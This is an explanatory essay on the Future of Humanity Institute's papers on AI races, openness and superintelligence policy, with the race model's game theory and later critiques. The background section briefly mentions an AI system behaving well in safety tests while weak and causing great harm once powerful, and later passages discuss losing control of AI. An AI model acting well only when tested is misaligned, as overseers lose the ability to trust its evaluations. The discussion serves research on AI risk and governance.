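# The Future of Humanity Institute's work on AI races and strategy, 2013 to 2018

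## What FHI was studying and how the three papers came about

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers to them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Between 2013 and 2018, Bostrom and a handful of colleagues wrote three papers on how the people, companies and states involved might handle the arrival of very powerful AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to model teams that neglect safety in order to finish first. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) is about whether AI developers should share their work. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) is about which aims of public policy would become more important if machines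 were about to surpass people.

### The institute and "AI strategy"

Sandberg, an FHI researcher, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that the institute's early work was largely on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to human survival, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. That chapter became the bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), and AI became one of the institute's main concerns.

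Stuart Armstrong joined FHI in 2011 to do technical research on AI safety. Carl Shulman was then at the Singularity Institute, a Californian group concerned with AI risk, though Oxford's repository record for *Racing to the precipice* (2013) lists all three authors under the Philosophy Faculty, which housed FHI. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale who had worked on the causes of war, was a research associate of FHI before moving there in 2017. Carrick Flynn arrived with a Yale law degree, volunteered for the most menial office tasks, and was managing research projects by 2016.

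The three papers came from a small circle of people. Bostrom is an author of all three. Shulman and Flynn helped with the manuscript of the openness paper, Armstrong and Dafoe commented on it, and Armstrong and Shulman commented on the policy paper. This overlap partly explains why the papers share a vocabulary and a picture of the future, and it means their agreement adds little to the case for that picture.

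These researchers distinguished "AI strategy" from technical work on making AI systems safe. In an update on its work, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) described AI safety as a matter of computer science, and AI strategy as the study of how geopolitics, institutions and long-run trends would shape the building of advanced AI. Dafoe connected the two in a 2017 talk in Boston. He conjectured that making an AI system do what its builders want might not be so hard if they have time to test the finished system, and might be almost impossible if they have none. Computer scientists can design the tests, but whether a developer with close rivals will wait for the results depends on incentives. Bostrom (2017) drew much the same distinction in a set of slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, where the control problem is how to get AI to do what its designers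 intend.

Research on AI strategy was less developed than research on AI safety. Dafoe relayed a remark from the 2017 Asilomar conference on AI that strategy was where safety research had been two years earlier.

### What the papers take for granted

All three papers start from a picture of the future without arguing for it. Machines may reach superintelligence, or AI that greatly outstrips human cognitive ability across almost all fields. They may get there fast, because early versions could design better ones, a feedback loop known as an intelligence explosion. Whoever gets there first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to determine the world's future. One possible result is a singleton, Bostrom's word for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to solve global coordination problems. The transition may also pose an existential risk, meaning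 a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential.

Armstrong and colleagues point to other people's arguments that AI could be powerful and dangerous, then "simply assume" a chance of disaster that rises as a team skimps on precautions. In the policy paper, Bostrom and colleagues say they are assuming that superintelligence will arrive this century, and they invite anyone who rejects this to read on as an intellectual exercise. As some support, they cite surveys of machine-learning researchers in a footnote. The majority view was that human-level machine intelligence would more likely than not exist by 2050 (in one survey) or 2060 (in another), with a 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that.

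The race model assumes that finishing first brings a large prize and that haste increases the danger. Its equations don't depend on how fast AI improves once somebody has built it, and Armstrong and colleagues note that the model fits other technology races too. The policy paper assumes much more, since most of its argument depends on AI bringing extreme and sudden change. A reader who doubts the intelligence explosion therefore has more reason to object to the policy paper than to the race model.

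The race model in particular uses two technical terms. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice, and it need not be good for anyone. An information hazard is a harm that comes from people knowing something true, such as when a team learns how close its rival is and takes more risks as a result.

Arguments for the premises appear elsewhere, including in an extended abstract on AI arms races by Shulman and Armstrong (2011). To support the premise of a decisive advantage, they noted that the first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so gaps of years between leading states are normal even when spying and cooperation speed up the followers. A state that lags by a few months can ordinarily still deter the leader with older weapons, but it might not be able to if an intelligence explosion squeezed many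 generations of technology into those months. On the danger of accidents, they argued that an AI system could behave well in safety tests while it was weak and do great harm once it was powerful.

*Superintelligence* makes the argument at greater length. Bostrom treats the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it, as Brundage explains in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, a review of the book. Once the system supplies most of the effort, growth could become very rapid. Brundage thought that the book "hardly settles the issue" and gathered three objections from 2014 and 2015. The economist Robin Hanson, himself an FHI associate, held that intelligence is a collection of many separate skills that can't all be improved in one place, so no single project could pull far ahead of the world. The researcher Katja Grace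 found surprisingly little evidence that more funding for a technology makes it progress faster, which weakens the claim that more effort would bring faster growth. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suggested that machines might hit a wall of growing complexity, perhaps the same one that limits human brains.

Hanson's objection matters most for the race model. If no project can get far ahead of the others, finishing first is worth less, and a team would take less risk to do it. The other two objections mainly concern how quickly AI would advance and how far.

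### From an arms-control paper to an Oxford volume

Shulman had been writing about AI races for four years before the race model appeared. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) addressed a dispute over using regulation to slow AI down. Opponents argued that competition between jurisdictions would defeat regulation, as they thought it had defeated efforts against nuclear proliferation, and Shulman set out where the nuclear comparison fails. The abstract with Armstrong followed in April 2011 and promised a "simple game-theoretic model" in the full paper. Accident risk in that model was to depend on the number of competitors, random noise in development times, how much speed a competitor could gain by taking extra risk, and how strongly each one preferred to be the first to develop safe AI. Neither author gave FHI as an affiliation. Sandberg fairly credits the institute with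 noticing race dynamics early, but Shulman brought the subject to it.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published their model in October 2013 as FHI Technical Report 2013-1. It has close counterparts to most of those ingredients, but its best-known result concerns what the teams know about each other's abilities, which was not on the 2011 list. The competitors also changed, from mostly states in the earlier abstract to "teams" of any kind in the report. The journal *AI & Society* published the paper, *Racing to the precipice*, online in 2015 and in print in 2016 (volume 31, pages 201–206).

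In between, Bostrom summarized the model in a box in the *Superintelligence* chapter "The strategic picture" to illustrate how a race can erode safety. Brundage does not mention it in his review, but he complains that the closing chapters, though lucid, are abstract. Bostrom wants AI projects to collaborate, for instance, but does not explain how anyone could get competing companies to invest in one another. The same criticism would apply to the policy paper, which leaves concrete proposals to later work.

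The book's success brought funding. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, ran a grants programme with donations from Elon Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom*, reports that $1.5 million was recommended for a joint Oxford-Cambridge centre on AI policy led by Bostrom. The proposal's rationale was that policy for nuclear fission and other powerful technologies had often come after the technology, and that safety strategies for superintelligence might take decades to put in place, so work on them had to start before anyone could build it. The result was the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, which Kumar dates to 2015 and Sandberg to 2016.

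The openness paper is first on Kumar's list of the grant's publications. Bostrom finished it in April 2016, as Technical Report 2016-1, a few months after OpenAI was founded. He knew of no earlier academic work directly on the paper's question. *Global Policy* published the article, Bostrom (2017), in May 2017 (volume 8, issue 2, pages 135 to 148).

Kumar also lists work in progress, including an early draft by Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher. Its message, more hopeful than the race model's, is that rational players might have strong incentives to avoid a race to the precipice. So the 2013 result was not a settled view even inside the institute.

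The policy paper has the most complicated history of the three. Bostrom and colleagues released it as a working paper in December 2016, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016*. That text, version 3.4, was titled "Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence" (desiderata are qualities that a good policy should have). They later shortened the title to "Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI", and by version 4.3, in 2018, had changed it to "Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach". The paper appeared under that title in 2020 in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which S. Matthew Liao edited for Oxford University Press.

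The paper's title and tone both changed between 2016 and 2018. The 2016 abstract opens by claiming that machine superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". The 2018 version, by the same authors, refers to a "speculative prospect" and a "hypothetical policy context". The 2016 abstract also does not mention the vector field, the device that lets the later paper address readers of any political persuasion.

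Dafoe set up the Governance of AI Program at FHI in 2017, and it became the institute's largest team. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), a research agenda for the new field, already used the name Centre for the Governance of AI. In 2021 the team left the university to escape administrative restrictions. It has continued as an independent organisation, GovAI, which lists *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* among its research.

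The Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020 and announced in late 2023 that it would not renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI's farewell statement attributed the closure to "increasing administrative headwinds" from the faculty. That is FHI's side of the story. Sandberg gives much the same account, but concedes that FHI put too little effort into its relations with the university and several times misjudged how its messages would be received.

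### What Oxford has claimed for the work

The fullest official statement of FHI's influence on AI policy is *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, an "impact case study" that Oxford submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF). The REF is the national assessment that helps decide how much public research money each UK university gets, so Oxford had a financial interest in how assessors judged this account of its own work.

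Its six research references include the openness paper and the policy paper but not the race model. Most of the impact Oxford claims comes from *Superintelligence*, which sold more than 250,000 copies, was translated into 31 languages and had an online audience of over seven million. The narrative cites the openness paper once, as a "see also" in a remark on international race dynamics, and never cites the policy paper. No law, company rule or grant in the document traces back to any of the three papers.

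Documents support some of what Oxford reports about FHI's other work. A House of Commons committee report recommended a standing commission on AI and cited oral evidence from Owen Cotton-Barratt, an FHI researcher. OpenAI said it would adopt several recommendations from a 2020 report on checking developers' claims, to which FHI researchers had contributed. Open Philanthropy wrote that Bostrom's work had directly influenced its decisions. Open Philanthropy was also FHI's largest funder, but its published reports from 2015 and 2016 do cite Bostrom.

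In other cases, the only link is that one event followed another. Oxford writes that a House of Lords committee called for more PhD places in AI, and asked that applicants for research grants show awareness of possible misuse, "following" testimony from Bostrom and written evidence from FHI. The request about misuse sounds like FHI, but almost any university witness might have asked for more PhD places.

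The same caution applies to similarities between the papers and statements from the industry. Dafoe's 2017 talk quotes the head of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on the need to avoid "a harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety. This is the race model's central worry, but an executive with competitors could have reached it without reading any game theory. There is firmer evidence of contact over the openness paper, in which Bostrom thanks DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, for comments and discussion. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether the conversation changed what DeepMind later published or withheld.

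## The race model: why competing teams cut safety

Armstrong and colleagues built their model to find out how far rational teams would cut safety to finish first, and what would make them cut less.

### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability c, its skill at building AI, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for full precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. For example, a team with a capability of 1.2 that takes every precaution scores 0.2. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.9 that takes half the precautions and scores 0.4, and the chance of disaster is then 50 per cent.

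The upper limit µ determines how much skill matters. A team that drops all its precautions gains at most one point. If µ is 10, one point rarely changes who wins, but if µ is 0.1, it nearly always does.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0, a team does not care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

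Suppose that no team knows any capability, not even its own. All the teams are then in the same position, so in a symmetric equilibrium they all choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the expected gain is ε × se/µ. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. That costs it ε/n. Cutting stops paying when se/µ = 1/n, which gives

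s = µ/(en),

or full safety if µ is at least en. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1, both take half the precautions. With ten teams they take a tenth. Nobody gains from this, because each team still wins with probability 1/n, as it would have if all of them had been careful.

If each team knows its own capability, x, but not the others', it wins when all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/µ)ⁿ⁻¹. Weighing gain against risk as before gives the condition se(n − 1) = x(1 − s′), where s′ is the rate at which safety rises with capability. The solution is s = x/K, with K = en − e + 1, again capped at 1. Strong teams therefore take fewer risks than weak ones, since they will probably win anyway and have more to lose from a disaster.

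If every team knows every other team's capability, only the top two matter. Let Δ be the leader's margin in capability. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up would have to drop its own safety below s − Δ, so it could expect a payoff of at most s − Δ from winning. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose (up to 1) without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. A leader with a margin of 0.3 over a bitter enemy (e = 1) takes 30 per cent of full precautions, and a leader with no margin takes none.

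### What the teams know, and how many there are

The overall risk of disaster is the winner's average shortfall in safety across all the capabilities that the teams might have had.

| What teams know | Winner's safety level | Risk if µ is low | Risk if µ is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Own capability | x/K | 1 − nµ/((n+1)K), for µ < K | Kⁿ/((n+1)µⁿ) |
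| All capabilities | Δ/e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)), for µ < e | 1 − µ/(e(n+1)) + (µ−e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)µⁿ) |

Some worked values show how much the answer depends on the circumstances.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | µ | Risk: nothing known | Risk: own capability known | Risk: all capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
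| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.7% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 4.0% | 27% |

According to the paper's abstract, the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities and their own. The top row fits this claim, but in the next two rows teams are safer when they know everything than when each knows only about itself. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this sizeable exception in the body of the paper. By their formulas, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge for any number of teams whenever µ is below e and e is below 1. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, private knowledge becomes safer only once µ passes about 1.67.

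The two cases differ because risk comes from different situations. Under private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. As µ rises, the probability of this falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ. Under public information, the winner is reckless if one rival is close behind, and the probability of that falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/µ.

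Throughout the model, complete ignorance is never worse than either kind of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research in 2013 was close to complete ignorance, since groups knew what resources they had but not how hard the task was. That description fits less well now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as "confident we know how to build AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task). Once developers know roughly where they stand, the practical choice is between private and public knowledge, and neither is always better in the model.

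Adding teams usually raises the risk. It always does under public information, and it does under complete ignorance unless µ is high enough for every team to be fully careful. But if teams know only their own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56 to 72 per cent at µ = 1 and lowers it from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent at µ = 4. The risk can fall because, with more teams, the best one is less likely to be weak enough to cut safety. This benefit is slight and would disappear if the teams learned each other's capabilities, since five teams with public information run a 27 per cent risk at µ = 4.

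### What Armstrong and colleagues recommend

"Racing to the Precipice" bases its advice on the model's four quantities. Lower enmity always helps, so the paper suggests building trust between nations and groups, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims and merging into joint projects, which also reduces the number of teams. With enough trust, teams could agree to keep safety above the equilibrium level. Little can be done about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, but funders could favour technical approaches in which risk-taking brings little advantage.

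Armstrong and colleagues advise teams to share more information where capability matters little and enmity is low, and otherwise to keep it secret. They add in a footnote that secrecy can get in the way of building trust. This is a serious problem for their advice as a whole, because secrecy is most useful when enmity is high, which is also when trust is most needed. The model cannot be used to weigh secrecy against trust, because it treats enmity as a fixed number that secrecy does not change.

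### What happens when the assumptions change

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the contest. Two states compete, and a higher score only improves a state's odds of winning, by an amount that depends on a number m, called decisiveness. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65 per cent chance of winning, and at m = 60 it gives more than 99 per cent. As m grows without limit, their model approaches the 2013 one.

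They find that public information is less risky than private information unless decisiveness is high. When it is high, two states that know they are level are each tempted to cut safety, because the smallest edge would settle the race. With some luck involved, a small edge is worth much less, and both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability respond more slowly. In their simulated example (µ = 1.44, e = 0.9), public information becomes riskier than private information once m passes 6. The example is a better guide to the direction of the effect than to its size, since the 2013 formulas give a risk of about 49 per cent for both at those values. Complete ignorance remains at least as safe as private information.

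So the warning about public knowledge applies mainly to bitter rivals near the end of a race, when everyone can see what it takes to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists on several sides were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 much of the uncertainty was gone, and the American project put speed first.

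Their other historical cases are less convincing. They attribute the American missile build-up of the late 1950s to a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead, which fits a team gambling because it thinks it is weak. But the danger came from the size of the arsenals, not from a missile programme that skimped on precautions and harmed everybody. They also use South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case of a small gap with a capable leader, although South Africa was far behind both superpowers.

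Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions count. If the loser also runs dangerous tests, each state's caution slows only that state but benefits both, so both take less care, and the 2013 model was too optimistic on this point.

Another assumption is that each team makes one choice and then the race ends. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study states that can deploy a technology at once or wait until they understand its risks better. In the 2013 model with public information, a laggard that catches up always makes the race more dangerous, because the leader's margin shrinks. Stafford and colleagues find that catching up adds to the danger if the two sides are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, because the laggard then holds back from the risky technology until it has caught up. But a capable laggard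 facing a bitter enemy is willing to deploy the technology while it is behind, so catching up reduces the shared risk.

They also find that making a dangerous technology somewhat safer can lead states to deploy it when they otherwise would not. The extra use then offsets part of the safety improvement, or even outweighs it. The 2013 model could not produce this result because it does not include safety research.

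Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, change both the choices and the payoffs. Two states either pause, with full safety, or race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if they win. The four kinds of outcome are:

- *Safe Harmony*, in which both pause;
- *Preemption*, in which both race;
- *Trust*, in which each will pause if it expects the other to;
- *Subversion*, in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

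Roussel and colleagues credit the last two partly to a new feature of their payoffs. A safe win pays 1, a safe loss pays 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe pays −C, where C has no upper limit. They contrast this with the 2013 model, in which disaster always pays 0, but the payoffs differ only in scale. Adding C to every payoff and dividing by 1 + C changes no player's choices and gives payoffs of 1, 1 − W/(1 + C) and 0. These are the 2013 payoffs with enmity e = W/(1 + C), so making the catastrophe worse is equivalent to lowering enmity. With W = 1 and C = 9, for example, enmity is 0.1, which Armstrong and colleagues had already covered.

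The novelty is that each state must choose either to race or to pause. Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and the lowest level of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues plot. If both are pausing and one decides to race, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to 12 per cent. If its rival is already racing, joining in raises its chance of winning from 18 to 50 per cent, but the chance of catastrophe rises only from 12 to 15 per cent. Racing is therefore much more tempting for a state when its rival already is, because most of the danger is already present. By their formulas, both states race if C is below about 1.6, and both pause if it is above about 8.9. Between those values, either outcome is stable. This middle range corresponds to an enmity between 0.10 and 0.39 in the 2013 model.

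Emery-Xu and colleagues also include luck, but they let states choose any level of safety and find a single equilibrium in each case. The trust problem therefore seems to depend on governments having only two options. Roussel and colleagues believe governments do decide roughly this way, but concede that a middle option of continuing with more safety would be more realistic.

They also suggest that a moratorium is becoming more plausible, because experts, the public and governments increasingly see losing control of AI as very harmful. Their evidence is mostly from 2023 and 2024 and includes President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But the Trump administration that followed wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*.

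One part of the 2013 advice holds up well under these changes. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more enmity never makes states more careful, whatever they know, and Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller winner's advantage makes it easier for both sides to pause. The advice on secrecy holds up much less well.

### Is AI development this kind of race?

Those who want the United States to race accept many of the model's assumptions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage and that the survival of the free world was at stake. The same year, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. On this view, if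 the United States held back, an authoritarian state would develop the technology instead and might use it to make its rule permanent.

Supporters of racing also have an argument about safety. Aschenbrenner wrote that with a healthy lead, the United States could "cash in" part of it, if necessary, to spend more time making AI safe. The 2013 model partly supports this. With public information, the leader's safety level is Δ/e, so a larger lead means a safer winner. But the model takes each team's capabilities as given, so it leaves out how a team gains its lead and how rivals react in the meantime.

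Critics focus on that reaction. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner military dominance. A nuclear-armed rival would then have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. The rival might hold off if it thought it could still win the race, but the race would have to be close, which would leave the leader no spare time for safety. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner's plan needs a government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would do so.

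Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves the other with 0. In their example of how such a race could start, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If it regards the two outcomes as equally bad, it will go ahead. Reliable evidence that the Chinese figure was below 10 per cent would reverse the decision, which is why they put so much weight on verification.

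The payoffs in this illustration are assumptions, and others assume different ones. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the RAND Corporation, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries choosing between normal and accelerated development. They find that the countries are likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. They also object that the 2013 model leaves out the incentives behind investment decisions. This is only partly fair, because the model includes enmity, which is such an incentive, but it does ignore what a country earns from AI along the way. The disagreement is largely about how bad losing would be compared with a catastrophe, which game theory can't settle.

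Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue against racing, starting from the values its supporters assign to each outcome. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the risks, which include nuclear instability and less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. This change alone does not make it rational to hold back, since a side that races still gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races.

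Their case therefore depends on two further claims. First, a country can use cooperation, and perhaps deterrence, to influence whether its rival races. Second, winning may be worth less than it seems, because dominance might require a very long lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the model or sabotaging the project. In the 2013 model, making winning worth less amounts to lowering enmity.

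There is disagreement over whether the United States and China are racing at all. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Armstrong and colleagues thanked for discussions in 2013, wrote a paper with Stephen Cave in 2018 on the rhetoric and risks of an AI race. Rendall and colleagues quote his more recent conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not obviously talk or act as if it were trying to get there first, and add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips, which is hard to reconcile with an all-out race. However, Roussel and colleagues report that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan isn't a national strategy, but it makes it harder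 to assume that China is indifferent. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China may feel compelled to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

Even if they are right about China, the 2013 model could still apply, because its competitors are teams, which need not be states. Abraham and colleagues mention that Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, urged the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Companies in one country can compete like this without a Chinese rival, and their government could restrain them by ordinary regulation, which is much harder to do between states.

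## Openness in AI development: what it speeds up and what it makes harder

In the race model, a developer with a rival close behind takes more risks. Sharing research tends to narrow the gap between rivals, and in 2016 the leading AI companies shared much of theirs. In "Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development", Bostrom examined whether more sharing would be good for the world in the long run. He concluded that openness about safety methods and goals would probably be beneficial, while publishing code and scientific results might help at first but could make the arrival of superintelligence more dangerous.

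### What openness means, and its near-term effects

Bostrom uses "openness" as shorthand for promptly releasing code and publishing algorithms and scientific insights. Developers can also be open, to varying degrees, about their data, safety techniques, capabilities, goals or plans. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and released free software tools, but each could have been more open, for instance by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow its research discussions and management meetings.

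In the short term, free code lets more people use existing techniques. Bostrom expects this benefit to be small, because so much was already public. The effect on new research is harder to predict. Companies invest partly because they hope to profit from ideas that others don't have, so a law or custom that made companies share them could reduce investment. Companies would still have some reasons to invest, since copying takes time, a company that gives away software can sell support for it, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Sharing also stops researchers from duplicating one another's work.

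Bostrom thinks that a general rule in favour of openness could either speed up AI or slow it down, but that a single laboratory that shared its basic research would probably speed it up. He expects faster progress to be good on balance in the near and medium term, despite worries about weapons, surveillance and lost jobs. He is largely extrapolating from earlier technology, which has made people much richer over time.

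### How sharing could remove the option to pause

For the long term, Bostrom asks how openness affects the control problem and the political problem, which is how to get those whom AI empowers to use it for the common good. His main argument against openness concerns control:

1. If all developers have the same algorithms and code, they differ mainly in computing power and data, so more of them will be close to the front.
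2. A developer with a narrow lead can't stop, or run a weaker system, without losing that lead.
3. Making advanced AI safe may require one or the other.
4. A careful developer may then have to choose between skipping the safety work and letting a less careful rival go first. Either way, existential risk rises.

The third step is the least certain. Bostrom imagines a control method that needs six months of work after the rest of the system is finished, perhaps because nobody can design or test it before then, or a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. A developer with a long lead could accept the delay or the slower speed for a while, and use the time to find a better method or negotiate a worldwide agreement against unsafe systems. In a close race with many competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without safeguards.

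The argument depends heavily on these hypothetical figures. A narrow lead is enough if the final safety work takes two weeks, but no realistic lead is enough if it takes ten years, however secretive the developers are. Openness matters most in between, where secrecy would give the leader enough time and sharing would not. The first step of the argument is also weaker if one developer has far more computing power than the rest, because sharing algorithms then does little to close the gap.

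Openness could also bring superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare. Safety researchers already share most of their work, so additional openness would mainly help people making AI more capable. But an earlier superintelligence might prevent disasters from other sources, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war. Bostrom gives both points little weight because he doubts that a modest increase in openness would change the speed of progress much.

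### Outside scrutiny and goodwill

Openness might also help with control, because it lets outsiders work on making a system safer. It also lets them make the system more powerful, but Bostrom gives two reasons to think it would help safety more. First, developers get frequent feedback on whether a system works and much less on whether it is safe, so they can more easily deceive themselves about safety, and outsiders can correct them. Second, outsiders have less to gain from a more powerful system, so they may put more of their effort into safety. Outsiders might dilute an unusually careful group's focus on safety, but Bostrom warns that most groups will think they are unusually careful.

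Openness may also build goodwill. Developers who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to rush and more reason to cooperate. In the race model's terms, sharing research makes a leader safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead. Bostrom does not estimate either effect. The lead may also shrink before enmity does, because a competitor can use a published algorithm immediately, while trust may take years to build.

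### Would many AI systems keep one another in check?

OpenAI's founders made a political argument for openness. One of them, Elon Musk, said in 2015 that if everyone had AI powers, no small set of individuals could have "AI superpower". Bostrom agrees that openness makes a small group less likely to capture the future.

Bostrom is much more sceptical of a related idea, that having many AI systems of similar strength would limit the damage if people lost control of one of them. He points out that competition among modern humans did little to help the other human-like species that once shared the planet with them. Systems built from the same public code might all have the same flaw, and systems that are safe separately might interact badly, as simple trading programs did in the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010. A balance of power might also end as soon as one system made a breakthrough. Even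 if a balance did help, a single developer might be better placed to create one, by building several systems of equal strength.

In the most favourable version, AI systems with different goals compete for human customers, as companies do. But companies operate under states that can enforce the law. Bostrom suggests that without such a state, people might be more like the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which had to seek safety by siding with a strong power.

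Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, defended open models in a 2024 open letter partly by arguing that outsiders can inspect them and that large institutions with widely deployed AI could check the power of smaller malicious users. The second argument avoids some of Bostrom's objections because it relies on the defenders having more computing power rather than on an even balance of power. It is a reasonable answer to misuse by criminals, but it doesn't help if the largest developer loses control of its own system or skips safety work because of a close race.

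Bostrom also worries about a world with too many independent powers. If somebody eventually finds a cheap way to engineer a devastating microorganism, and defending against it remains very expensive, then the more groups that can make it, the more likely it is that one of them releases it. A singleton could prevent this, but openness makes a singleton less likely. Many people could share control of a singleton, so Bostrom can oppose rule by a small group and still see the lower chance of a singleton as a drawback of openness.

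### Why openness can help either large or small groups

If everyone has the same algorithms, computing power matters more. Rich companies and governments can buy it, so openness could strengthen those who are already powerful. But if computing power is plentiful and one final idea is missing, openness helps small groups, because they no longer have to find all the earlier ideas themselves.

Bostrom illustrates the second case with a model he calls too simple to be realistic. Building AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. A researcher working alone for y years finds a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), and all k ideas with probability pᵏ. Over the same period, a closed group of n researchers who pool their work finds a given idea with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny), and all k with probability qᵏ, so the group is (q/p)ᵏ times as likely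 as the lone researcher to succeed.

With r = 0.1, a lone researcher has a 9.5 per cent chance of finding each of three ideas within a year, and so a 0.086 per cent chance of finding all three. A group of ten has a 63 per cent chance of finding each idea and a 25 per cent chance of finding all three, so it is about 293 times as likely to succeed. With only one idea to find, it would be 6.6 times as likely. If everybody shares their ideas and whoever adds the last one wins, a group of ten is about ten times as likely to win as a lone researcher.

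The figure of 293 exaggerates the advantage in a race, because it compares the chances of succeeding within a year rather than of finishing first. If the group and the lone researcher both keep working until one of them has all three ideas, the group wins about 110 times as often, which is still far more than ten. Because Bostrom did not know whether hardware or ideas would be the bottleneck, he could not say whether openness would strengthen or weaken existing powers overall.

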